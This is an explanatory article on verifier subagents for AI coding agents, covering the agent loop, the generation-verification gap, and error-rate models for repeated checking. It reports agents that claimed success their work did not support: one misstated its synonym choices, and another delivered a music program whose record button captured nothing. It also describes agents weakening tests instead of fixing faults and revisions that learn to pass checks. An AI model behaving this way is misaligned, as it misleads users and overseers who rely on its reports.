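# Verifier subagents: how looped checking reduces AI agent errors, and why knowing when to check is hard to teach

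## What a verifier subagent is and what it is meant to catch

A verifier subagent is a separate run of a language model that checks an AI agent's work for mistakes. It reports them to the agent, which fixes them before anyone accepts the result. Most of the examples come from programming, partly because coding agents now work for hours unsupervised, and partly because hidden tests can determine afterwards whether the code does what the task required.

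### Agents, harnesses and context

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools (for example, to read a file or run a command) and reading the results. The software around the model is called the harness. *How Claude Code works*, part of the manual for Anthropic's coding agent, describes it as the layer that supplies the tools and manages what the model sees.

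*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request and its own standing instructions, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a tool call request or a message to the user. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of these calls. The cycle ends when the model sends a message without requesting another tool call, typically to report that the work is done, and the harness returns control to the user.

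So the work ends when the model reports that it is finished, and no step in the basic cycle checks whether it is. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent returns work it judges to be finished and a person then tests it by hand.

A model's context is everything it has in front of it at a given step: the request, its own earlier messages, the files it has read, and the output of every command. The context window is the maximum size of the context, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Long tasks fill the window, and Anthropic's best-practice guide for Claude Code warns that a model makes more mistakes and loses earlier instructions as the window fills. For checking, the contents of the context matter at least as much as its length. By the time an agent finishes, its context holds all the assumptions that led to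 the result, so it starts from them when it reviews its own work.

A subagent is a separate model run, with its own context, that does one part of a job and reports back to the main agent. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives typical uses, such as searching a large body of code without filling the main conversation with dozens of files. A subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation, but Claude Code also has a type called a fork, which starts with a copy of it. A fork would carry over the main agent's assumptions, which makes it poorly suited to reviewing that agent's work.

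The verifier is whatever judges the work, and a verifier subagent is a subagent with that job. Critic, evaluator, reviewer and checker are other names for the same role.

### One loop, from claim to repair

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) reports runs of coding agents with and without verifiers on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automatic graders, and prints some of them step by step. One of these runs shows the whole loop.

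The task is to write a regular expression, a kind of search pattern, that finds the last date on every log line containing an IP address. The main agent, which runs on the model MiniMax-M2.5, writes a pattern, tests it on sample lines, saves it to a file and reports that it works. An ordinary harness would end the task at this point.

In this harness, the announcement starts a second model run, the verifier, which uses a different model (Qwen3.7-Plus) and a fresh context. The verifier receives the task, a record of the agent's file changes, and command-line access to the sandbox, the isolated machine where the agent worked. It does not receive the agent's reasoning. Its instructions are to list the requirements, weight them by importance, test each one by running the actual product, and report defects without touching the agent's files. It may write throwaway tests in a temporary folder.

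One of those tests is the line "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1". The pattern should return the date but returns nothing. The verifier reports that the work passes seven of its eight checks and that the task is not done. It also explains that the agent's pattern fails when the date comes before the address.

The harness passes the finding to the main agent as a message. The agent's first repair also returns nothing on the failing line. The agent spends about a dozen more steps debugging, saves a new pattern and stops again. The harness accepts this second delivery without another check, as is standard in the study. The new pattern then passes the benchmark's own grader.

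Each such pass of review and revision is called a round. Some harnesses allow several rounds, and the verifier checks the work again after each repair. A loop can also end when the verifier approves or time runs out. Zhang and colleagues report another run in which the verifier correctly found that a program did not finish cleaning up after a cancellation, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair.

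The same model also attempted the regular-expression task without a verifier. It tested its work there too, and all 39 cases passed, but its solution failed the grader. In the test lines that Zhang and colleagues print from that run, the address always comes before the date. The agent had assumed this order in both the pattern and the tests, so the tests could not expose the mistake.

### The errors a loop is there to catch

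Wrong results are the easiest errors to picture. In another task from the same study, an agent had to rewrite an old COBOL program in Python so that both produced identical files. The files matched for the ordinary transactions the agent tried. The verifier tried a transaction that made an account balance negative. The Python program wrote a minus sign, which the COBOL field had no room for, so its file was 103 bytes instead of 102. Given that case, the agent reproduced the error and fixed it.

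Skipped work is harder to see, because the finished parts can hide it. Anthropic describes an experiment in which agents built a browser-based music production program from a one-line request. The result looked good and much of it worked. The evaluator, which clicked through the running program as a user would, found in its first round that audio clips could not be moved along the timeline, and in its second that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound from the microphone. The written plan called for both functions, but the agent had built only the controls.

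An agent can also do careful work on the wrong requirement. Zhang and colleagues report a task in which the agent had to save the links of a network to a table, with each link pointing in a prescribed direction. The agent checked that the files existed and had the right number of rows, but neither check could detect that the links were reversed. In the paired run, which had no verifier, an instruction to test the product was enough to make the agent revisit the rule about direction.

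A verifier is also meant to catch claims of success that the work doesn't support. In one task from the same study, an agent had to shorten lines of a document to fit the page, and could only do so by swapping in synonyms from a permitted list. Its closing message said that it had used permitted synonyms and, as verification, that the document compiled without errors. The document did compile, but the grader rejected it because some of the swaps were not on the list, which compiling doesn't check. Such errors do extra damage because the closing message is often all that a busy user reads. Anthropic's best-practice guide therefore advises users to have the agent show the command it ran and the output it got, so that they don't have to take its word.

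These classes overlap. In the regular-expression run, the agent misread a requirement, produced a wrong result, and reported the task as finished. A reviewer can nearly always find something to improve outside these classes, so Anthropic recommends telling it to flag only what affects correctness or the stated requirements.

### What a verifier subagent is easily confused with

An automatic test is a script that runs the product and returns pass or fail. It is easy to repeat but covers only what its author thought of. A verifier reads the task and works out what needs testing, often writing its own test scripts on the spot, as in the loop above. Where a good set of tests already exists, the main agent can run it without help. Anthropic's course material for engineering teams recommends this for every task, provided the harness blocks edits to the test files while the agent is fixing code,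 so that the agent can't weaken a test instead of fixing the fault.

Running those tests is a self-check, in which the main agent checks its own work in the same context. The course material distinguishes this from a verifier subagent. The agent runs self-checks throughout the task, as often as the work requires, while the verifier runs once the agent believes it has finished. The verifier's fresh context keeps the assumptions behind the code from influencing the verdict. Teaching slides from UT Austin explain that when a model's earlier choices are still in context, it can easily go on agreeing with them. The slides also caution that a new context doesn't make the model any smarter and is useful because it is independent.

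Some harnesses blur this distinction. When an agent tries to finish, one design in the study by Zhang and colleagues sends it a message that an automated verification pass has found the task incomplete. The harness sends this message regardless of the state of the work, without running any such pass, and the agent goes back to check its own work. This is a completion gate, a harness rule that stops an agent from finishing until it has rechecked its work. It can catch real errors, as when MiniMax-M2.5 received the message and found the date-order fault in the regular-expression task without a verifier. Since both methods can catch the same error, one run with a verifier and one without are weak evidence of which method is better. Comparing them requires measuring how often each catches the error.

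Picking the best of several attempts also involves a judge. The harness has a model do the task several times, scores the results and keeps the highest-scoring one. It doesn't send findings back for the model to fix, so the method fails whenever every attempt contains the error. A verifier in a loop needs only one attempt, provided the agent can repair it.

Human review comes after all of these. Anthropic recommends that the person responsible for the code still approve each change. Because the test output is already attached, that person can concentrate on the change's intent and risks. A verifier subagent can do much of the mechanical checking, but it has only the task and the files as evidence of what the user wanted, and it bears no responsibility if the change turns out badly.

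### Where the idea came from

The word "verifier" is older than coding agents. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained a separate model to score candidate solutions, so that a system could generate many answers and keep the most promising. That verifier only selected answers and gave no feedback on how to improve them. In 2023, *Self-Refine*, by Madaan and colleagues, and *Reflexion*, by Shinn and colleagues, had models write comments on their own drafts or failed attempts and use them in the next try. Within the year, researchers were questioning whether models could correct themselves, including Huang and colleagues in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Other researchers let the critic run code and call tools so that it had firmer evidence to use, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues trained critics that point out bugs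 in programs.

Over 2025 and 2026 the makers of coding agents built verifiers into their harnesses. Claude Code has a command that sends the current changes to a fresh subagent to review for bugs. Verdent, another coding tool, includes a ready-made subagent named "verifier". The music program was built in a harness in which one agent plans, another builds and a third evaluates. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) reported this design in April. Evidence on how to organise the checks lagged behind, and Zhang and colleagues, who set out to compare 17 ways of doing it, complained that harness makers had mostly relied on rules of thumb.

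It remains to ask whether an agent with a verifier delivers enough fewer wrong results than the same agent without one to justify the extra work, and who decides when the verifier runs. In the regular-expression example, the harness called the verifier when the agent tried to finish. In Claude Code, a user can ask for a review, a project's standing instructions can require one, or a hook (a script that the harness runs at fixed moments) can force a check. The model can also start a subagent on its own judgement. A fixed rule applies the same check to a corrected typo as to a risky rewrite. Leaving the choice to the model avoids that waste, but it relies on the judgement of the same run whose mistakes are in question. The agent that failed the regular-expression task had 39 passing tests and no visible reason to ask for a second opinion.

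## Why checking can be easier than doing the work

In the regular-expression task, the main agent had to write a pattern that works on every possible log line. The verifier could show that the pattern was wrong by finding a single line on which it failed. Researchers call this kind of advantage the generation-verification gap, which is the difference between how well a model can judge answers and how well it can produce them. A verifier subagent is useful only where this gap exists, and the size of the gap varies a great deal from task to task.

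### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap by what filtering gains. Take a generator G that gives answer y to question x with probability G(y | x), and a verifier V that scores each answer. A function w turns the score into a weight, which in the simplest case is 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one again, gives a filtered generator, G_V. If J is the expected quality of the answers (for right-or-wrong questions, the share that is right), then

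gap(G, V) = J(G_V) − J(G)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60 of 100 attempts, and the verifier accepts 54 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Of the 64 accepted answers, 84% are correct, compared with 60% of all the answers, so the gap is 24 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the largest improvement possible. Here that is 24 points divided by 40, or about 0.6.

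The formal definition is stricter than the everyday one. If a model is right 95% of the time, a verifier that approves every answer is also right 95% of the time, but its gap is zero because it filters out no errors. The definition also assumes that the harness discards rejected answers, so it doesn't measure whether the agent can repair them, which is another part of what a loop does.

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. The gap grew as the verifier got larger and shrank as the generator got larger, because a stronger model's errors are harder to spot. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every model.

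Later work complicated both results. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine kinds of task and found that newer reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers. They attribute this to the models already checking while they solve. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. This measure is crude because a model that writes "let me check" may not be checking anything. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found that training a model to give better answers did not make it better at judging them.

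Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) did find a gap on facts in *The Future of Facts*. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with enough further training. This conflicts with the trivia result less than it seems to, because Song and colleagues had models filter their own answers, while Davidson and colleagues asked models to accept a true statement and reject a false one. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one too. A verifier working from memory could therefore pass outdated claims.

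### From a Sudoku to a page design

Solving a Sudoku takes search, while checking a completed grid only means looking for repeats in each row, column and box. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker can be turned into a solver by proposing candidates and testing each one, so solving is harder only because of the computation the search takes. Whether search can be avoided in general is the P versus NP question, an open problem in computer science.

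Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four Sudokus. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 9%, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised that to 26%. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that these models couldn't reason well enough for even this simple check because they had seen few examples of it in training. A program a few lines long could do the check without mistakes, so the check is easy in principle, but the checker still has to be able to do it.

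A failing unit test is nearly as convenient. A unit test runs a small piece of a program on a fixed input and compares the result with an expected value. It takes seconds, and when it fails it shows the input and the wrong output. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, and the expected value can be wrong. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites studies of the tests used to grade coding agents, which found that some wrong solutions passed and some correct ones failed.

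A formal proof is written in a language strict enough for a small program, the proof kernel, to check every step. Checking the proof is mechanical, even though finding it may take years. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a verifier: its verdicts must track the truth, it must take far less work than producing a candidate, and a model trained against it must not be able to learn to get it to accept wrong answers. Only proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games meet all three requirements today. Even a kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the theorem as written, so someone still has to read the statement to see whether it is the theorem they wanted.

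Checking loses most of this advantage when the work is a long proof in ordinary prose. A reader can reject the proof after finding one false step, but to approve it, they have to follow every step and fill in whatever the writer skipped. Models tend to check such work by redoing it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge solutions to problems with known answers, and found that the verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results. When a verifier rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its own working contained a mistake 39% of the time. Those problems had short final answers to compare, which a proof doesn't have. Lu and colleagues found that checking also lacked a shortcut for matrix multiplication, and for science and general-knowledge questions, where confirming an answer takes roughly the same knowledge as giving it.

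Some parts of a research conclusion are easier to check than others. A verifier can look up whether the agent ran the analysis it describes and whether the cited source contains the cited figure, but it may need a second experiment to find out whether the result holds up. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, distinguishes between whether a claim matches what the agent actually ran and whether evidence supports it. The survey concludes that training is often limited more by the difficulty of verifying an agent's behaviour than by the agent's ability.

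Page design has no agreed check. A verifier can confirm that the buttons work and the text doesn't overlap, but two competent designers may still disagree about whether the page is good. Davidson and colleagues put such work in a separate, aesthetic class because it is hard to measure objectively. One workaround is a rubric, a written list of criteria, which *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, uses for the visible parts of websites. *Rubric Curriculum RL* acknowledges that choosing work by an approximate judgement raises its expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any one piece is right.

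### Gathering evidence and passing judgement

These examples differ partly in whether the verifier gathers evidence. In some, it runs the code, opens the page in a browser, or reads the file that a claim refers to. In others, it judges the work using only the text and what it already knows, so it is likely to miss errors it would have made itself.

When a verifier runs the agent's pattern on a line and gets no match, the result is the same whether the verifier is a strong model or a weak one. The verifier still has to choose an input that could reveal an error and know roughly what the output should be, but both can be much easier than writing the pattern. A weaker model can therefore correct a stronger one. In the COBOL task described earlier, the verifier didn't even have to work out the expected output, because it could run the old program and compare files.

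In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) made an early case for using tools to check a model's answers. In their system, a model answered a question, checked the answer with a search engine or a code interpreter, wrote a critique and revised the answer. On factual questions, it could do this up to three times. To see how much the tool contributed, they also ran a version in which the model wrote its own evidence instead of searching for it.

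| ChatGPT, % correct | First answer | Revised without tool | Revised with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (ambiguous factual questions) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths, solved by writing programs) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |

On both sets of factual questions, most of the gain came from the search engine. With an older model, text-davinci-003, revising without search lowered the AmbigNQ score from 44.2 to 42.0. On maths the tool added little, perhaps because a model can check a short program by reading it but can't check an obscure fact that way. The models date from early 2023, and each one criticised its own answers, so the experiment supports using tools but doesn't test whether a separate verifier is better.

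OpenAI saw the same pattern in code review. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), a GPT-5 reviewer that could search the whole codebase and run programs caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines.

### Checks that call no model

Some checks need no judgement when they run. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) distinguishes gates, which are rules written in ordinary code, from judges, which are model calls. A gate might reject an answer because it is empty, repeats a tool's error message, or names a place in reply to a "who" question. A gate costs nothing per use and always gives the same verdict on the same input, but it misses any error its rule doesn't cover.

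Each question in the pilot required the agent to link four facts found among twenty paragraphs. Every version of the agent ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The plain agent answered none of the ten questions. It either used up its twelve steps or, with that limit removed, repeated the same tool call until the provider cut it off. The version with gates answered eight correctly and declined to answer the other two. Across the versions tested, gates made 24 rejections, eight of which led to a different answer that the system then accepted. Judges made three rejections, one of which led to a different, accepted answer.

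The "eight of ten" result comes from only five questions, each run twice. The gated version's second pass repeated its first exactly, so the real result is four out of five. Afoud and Wu report the same exact repetition for a version that also planned its steps, but they give its score as one correct answer in ten, which is impossible if both passes were identical. The gated version also had loop controls that the plain agent lacked, including one that blocks repeated tool calls. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone could explain why the gated version didn't get stuck. They draw no statistical conclusions, and note that one author built every version and that the scoring was not blind.

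No version ever gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot doesn't test the kind of error that most calls for a verifier. It does show that simple rules, or the loop controls used with them, can stop a small model from running forever. A judge also caught the agent submitting a literal placeholder as its answer, which all seven answer gates had let through. A new gate for that case took three lines of code. Afoud and Wu suggest running judges during development and adding gates for the errors they keep catching.

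### The argument for a cheap verifier

The argument for giving the checking to a cheaper, weaker model is that finding one failure takes less work than building the whole product. The main agent can also confirm a concrete failure for itself, so it doesn't have to trust the verifier.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct change to a program often needs a broad search and many tokens, while showing that a change is wrong usually needs a few well-aimed guesses and checks. Their reviewer found a large share of the serious problems that people had already confirmed, while using a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code. On small token budgets, it did worse on code written by a model than on code written by a person. The reviewer and the code writer were the same underlying model, so the result is evidence that checking can take less computation, but not that a less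 capable model could do it.

The larger difficulty is that some bad work produces no failure to find. If an agent leaves something out, no command crashes and no existing test fails. The evaluator of the music program caught the silent record button because a written plan called for recording. If the plan had left that out, the evaluator would have had nothing to compare the program with. Generating tests automatically doesn't solve this problem because, as *Aletheia* (2026) notes, such methods struggle to cover enough cases and to specify what an open-ended task should produce.

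Wrong goals are an even worse problem. *The Verification Horizon* describes every verifier as a stand-in for what the user intended, and users rarely spell that out in full. If a verifier misreads an ambiguous request the same way the main agent did, it will write tests for the wrong product, and the product will pass them.

Something similar can happen inside a single task. One of Afoud and Wu's questions asked for the son of a navigator who had explored the coast of a certain continent. The agent's plan went wrong at the second step, which returned a person's name. The third step treated that name as a region and returned James Cook. Each result was non-empty, of the expected type and present in the source paragraphs, so it passed every gate. The error was in how the steps fitted together. Afoud and Wu propose a gate to compare one step's output with what the next step needs, but the pilot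 didn't include it.

The main agent can confirm a failure by rerunning the verifier's test, as the agent in the COBOL task did when it reproduced the extra byte before fixing it. But rerunning a test only shows what a program does, and the dispute may be about what it should do. If the verifier has misread a requirement, its test will fail on correct code every time, and a main agent that defers to the verifier may break the code to make the test pass. The agent also has nothing to rerun when the complaint is that an argument is unconvincing or a layout is cluttered.

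A verifier weaker than the model it checks may not be good enough. Song and colleagues found that using a smaller model to check a larger one might save money but couldn't be relied on to improve the results. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers caught far fewer errors when a stronger model had written the solution. In mathematics, their Qwen2.5-72B verifier rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by a small Llama model but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. The stronger model's mistakes were consistent with one another and read like good reasoning. A small verifier sometimes matched GPT-4o, but mostly on very easy problems, very hard problems or the work of strong models, where neither verifier helped much.

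All of these verifiers only read and judged. The results are therefore strong evidence against using a cheap model as a judge, but much weaker evidence against using one as a verifier that runs the work. How useful such a verifier is in practice has to be measured. When a verifier can run something, a failure it reports is useful however weak the model is, because the main agent can rerun the failing case. But its approval covers only the cases it thought to try, and a weaker model may not think of the ones that matter. *The Verification Horizon* argues that the old intuition that checking is easier than doing the work is now reversing for coding agents, because producing a complex candidate has become easy and checking it reliably has become the harder job.

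## What repeated checking does to the error rate

A first estimate of a verifier's effect on an agent needs five numbers. The agent's initial accuracy, a, is the share of tasks it gets right before any check. The detection rate, s, is the share of wrong work that the verifier flags, and r is the chance that the agent then repairs it. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct work that the verifier flags, and b is the chance that the agent then breaks it.

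### One round and many rounds

Correct work stays correct unless the verifier flags it and the revision breaks it, which has probability fb. Wrong work becomes right only if the verifier flags it and the agent repairs it, which has probability sr. After one round, the share of correct work is therefore

a' = a(1 − fb) + (1 − a)sr

In a hypothetical example, an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right, with s = 0.6, r = 0.5, f = 0.1 and b = 0.2. Neither these values nor the results calculated from them below come from an experiment. The verifier flags 18 of the 30 wrong results, and the agent repairs nine of them. The verifier also flags seven of the 70 correct results, and the agent breaks 1.4 of those on average. Accuracy rises to 77.6% after this first round, 82.8% after a second and 86.3% after a third.

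The gains shrink because each round leaves less wrong work to repair and more correct work to break. They end when repairs and damage balance, which happens at

L = sr / (sr + fb)

In the example, the limit is 0.30/0.32, or 93.75%. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by 1 − sr − fb, which is 0.68 here. The starting accuracy affects how many rounds it takes to get close to the limit, but not the limit itself.

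The detection rate mostly affects the early rounds, while the false-alarm rate has more effect on the limit. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% would raise the first-round result from 77.6% to 82.1%, but the limit only to 95.7%. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise the first-round result only to 78.3%, but the limit to 96.8%.

Repeated checking lowers the accuracy of an agent that starts above the limit. Suppose the agent is right on 980 of 1,000 tasks and the other four numbers stay the same. The verifier flags 12 of the 20 wrong results, and the agent repairs six. But the verifier also flags 98 correct results, and the agent breaks about 20 of them. Accuracy falls from 98% to 96.6% after one round, and more rounds would bring it down towards 93.75%.

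Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recurrence for models that answer a question repeatedly. They measured how often a right answer stayed right (1 − fb in the notation above) and how often a wrong one became right (sr) in a single round, then used these rates to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions fitted closely over five rounds across eight models and eight datasets. Llama3-8B's accuracy converged on the same value wherever they set it at the start, from 0% to 100%. These experiments had no separate verifier. The model also saw only its latest answer in each round, so earlier rounds had less chance to influence later ones than in an agent with a long history.

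*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the limit on maths problems, again with models that rethink their own answers. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted and measured limits differed by an average of 2.88 percentage points across five datasets. Three of the predictions were off by at most 0.1 points, so the other two missed by about seven points on average. More rounds sometimes lowered accuracy. On a set of only 40 competition problems, QwQ-32B started at 85% and scored 87.5% with up to 8 rounds, 80% with up to 16, 75% with up to 32 and 80% with up to 64. The fall from 85% to 75% amounts to four problems. A weaker model that started at 72.5% on the same set improved on that score at every number of rounds tried.

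### When the loop should stop

The formula describes a loop that runs for a fixed number of rounds, whatever the verifier reports. A harness can also end the loop the first time the verifier accepts the work, in which case any errors it accepted are never checked again. In the example, the verifier accepts 12 of the 30 wrong results on the first check.

To find where this loop ends, let C be the chance that work which is now correct ends up correct, and W the same chance for work which is now wrong. Then

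C = (1 − f) + f[(1 − b)C + bW]

W = s[rC + (1 − r)W]

The example values give C = 0.987 and W = 0.423. Starting from 70% right, the final accuracy is 0.7C + 0.3W, or 81.8%. That is far below the 93.75% limit, but the loop averages only 1.4 rounds per task. It also reduces a strong agent's accuracy less, because most correct work passes the first check. The agent that starts at 98% ends at 97.6%.

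A stricter rule requires several passes in a row and restarts the count after each revision. The table compares these rules for the 70% agent, assuming each verdict is independent of earlier ones.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds per task | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 1 | 77.6% |
| Three rounds | 3 | 86.3% |
| Five rounds | 5 | 90.3% |
| First pass | 1.4 | 81.8% |
| Two passes in a row | 3.0 | 90.6% |
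| Three passes in a row | 4.6 | 95.5% |

Requiring two passes in a row does as well as running five fixed rounds because the extra rounds go mainly to work the verifier has flagged. Requiring three in a row exceeds the 93.75% limit, which applies only to loops that ignore the verdicts when deciding whether to stop.

A harness can combine any of these rules with a budget that caps the number of rounds, the time or the tokens. With the first-pass rule and a budget of three rounds, the verifier would still reject the work on only two or three tasks in 100 after the third round. The harness can hand those to a person as unapproved, which is more useful than delivering them as finished.

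Some loops revise the work in every round, even when the verifier has no complaint. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the accuracy of such a loop approaches r/(r + b), where r and b now describe every revision. With the example values, this limit is 71.4%, barely better than the agent's initial 70%. Most of the gain in the example therefore comes from not revising work the verifier has accepted.

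*Feedback Over Form* (2026) measured this difference with small code-writing models of one to three billion parameters. In one set-up, three rounds of forced revision broke 6, 7 and 22 more solutions than they fixed. When the harness ran the code and stopped revising once it passed, the number of solved problems rose with each round. The figures come from single runs, but the other set-ups show much the same pattern.

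Wu and colleagues propose deciding when to stop by estimating how likely the work is to be right. The estimate starts at the agent's usual accuracy and is updated after each verdict, and the agent revises only while the estimate is below r/(r + b). In the example, the estimate starts at 70%. An acceptance raises it to 84%, so the loop stops, and a flag lowers it to 28%, so the agent revises. For the 98% agent, the work still has an 89% chance of being right after a flag, because nearly all flags are false alarms. Under the rule, the agent then leaves the work alone, which would be a mistake if the flag came with a failing case that the agent could reproduce.

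Wu and colleagues report that, on school maths problems in a stress setting, the rule scored 60.6 points higher than five rounds of forced repair and averaged 0.72 repairs per problem. Much of that gap reflects how destructive the repairs were. In some runs, a revision broke correct work up to 94% of the time. They also warn that the share of work the verifier accepts can rise while the share that is right falls. With constant rates and a verifier that does better than chance, the two shares would rise and fall together. When they move in opposite directions, the revisions may be getting better at passing the check but not at the task.

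If the check gives a score instead of a verdict, the harness can keep the best version so far. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, studied this with programs that they scored on speed and memory use, giving zero to any that failed its tests. Under their rule, the harness keeps revising only while the expected improvement is worth the resources another round would use. Since good programs had less room to improve, this means stopping once the score passes a threshold. Three recent models made most of their gains in the first three or four rounds. Keeping the best version prevents the score from falling, but a revision can still break something that the tests don't cover.

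### Errors that the verifier misses every time

The round formula assumes that all work is either right or wrong, and that the rates stay the same across tasks and rounds. Most importantly, it assumes that misses are independent, so an error missed in one round has the same 60% chance of being caught in the next. A fixed test suite is the clearest exception. The agent that failed the regular-expression task would have passed its 39 tests however many times it reran them.

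Suppose the verifier always catches 60% of errors and never catches the other 40%. In the first round, its detection rate is still 60% and accuracy rises from 70% to 77.6%, so a one-round trial can't distinguish this case from the one the formula assumes. But 12 of the 30 wrong results now contain an error that no later round will find. False alarms make this worse, because each round breaks a little correct work and introduces some errors that the verifier can't catch. If the new errors have the same 60/40 split, accuracy peaks at 82.6% after four rounds, when the formula predicts 88.7%, and then falls.

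These persistent misses also change which stopping rule works best. Stopping at the first pass now gives 87.2% accuracy, which is better than before because a detectable error never slips past the verifier in a later round. Requiring two passes in a row lowers accuracy slightly, to 86.4%, because the second check finds none of the errors the verifier cannot detect but gives it another chance to raise a false alarm. Requiring several passes is therefore worthwhile only if later checks can find errors that earlier ones could not, for instance by trying different inputs.

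Real verifiers fall between these extremes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a study of automatic answer checkers in which mistakes on eight attempts at the same question had a correlation of 0.53, where zero would mean independence. Some of that correlation may only reflect how hard the question was. The survey also cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges gave about as much information as two independent votes, so adding models doesn't by itself make the checks independent.

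Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave an early account of what wrongly accepted work does to repeated attempts. Their loop makes no repairs. The model starts again from scratch until a solution passes the tests. If the rates are constant, the share of accepted solutions that are right is

a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − s)]

With the example values, accuracy can't exceed 84%, however many attempts the model makes. For a weaker model that is right 30% of the time, the limit is 49%. A model that succeeds on 60% of its first attempts would do better than that without any checking.

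Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original unit tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted solutions against a much larger set of hidden tests. The weaker the model, the more often its accepted solutions were wrong. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave one point for a correct solution and took away four for a wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. This is because easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder tasks, where more of the passing solutions are wrong. The study used older models and did not test repair, which gives the agent more information than a fresh start. But a repair loop that stops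 at the first pass has the same weakness, because the harness can't distinguish an accepted error from a correct result.

The repair rate can also change from round to round, because the easy errors get fixed first and the hard ones remain. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model had corrected about 20% of its errors after one round and gained little afterwards, while GPT-3.5 kept improving and had corrected 68% after three. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, whose errors more often came from setting up the problem wrongly. These are older models, and they corrected themselves without a verifier. A verifier that points out the faulty set-up might do more for DeepSeek, the stronger model.

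Failed attempts can also make later ones worse. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that wrong drafts left in a model's context bias its next attempts. GPT-OSS-20B gradually became less accurate as it refined its answers, while majority voting over independent attempts improved its accuracy. If an agent keeps every failed repair in its context, r may therefore fall, and the harness may do better to remove them before asking for another.

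### Checking each step or only the result

So far the verifier has judged finished work, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the result, the task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. If a verifier checks every step and the agent repairs four in five errors, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the task succeeds 82% of the time.

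A check at the end would also reach 82% if it led the agent to fix four in five of the same errors. Step-level checking has an advantage only when errors are easier to find or fix early. They often are, because the verifier has less to read and the agent hasn't yet built anything on the mistake. By the end, dozens of files may depend on one wrong assumption.

The 82% figure also leaves out false alarms, which matter much more when there are 100 checks. Suppose the verifier flags 10% of correct steps and the agent breaks a fifth of those. That breaks 2% of correct steps, and the chance of finishing the whole task correctly falls to 11%, compared with 37% without any checks. With these numbers, step-level checking helps only if false alarms break less than about 0.8% of correct steps.

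Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, avoid most of that damage by replacing each rejected step with a newly generated one instead of editing it. They prove that a verifier can turn a weak generator into a strong one this way, provided the generator has some chance of producing a correct next step. A model that gets each step right one time in five would get ten in a row right about once in ten million attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to 20 tries per step, it would get all ten right 89% of the time.

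In this set-up, accepting a wrong step is usually worse than rejecting a right one, because later steps build on the accepted error, while a rejected step only has to be tried again. Balcan and colleagues therefore give the verifier a separate, stricter limit on wrong acceptances. Their examples show that this limit can be too strict, since allowing one more wrong acceptance can sometimes prevent a very large number of wrong rejections.

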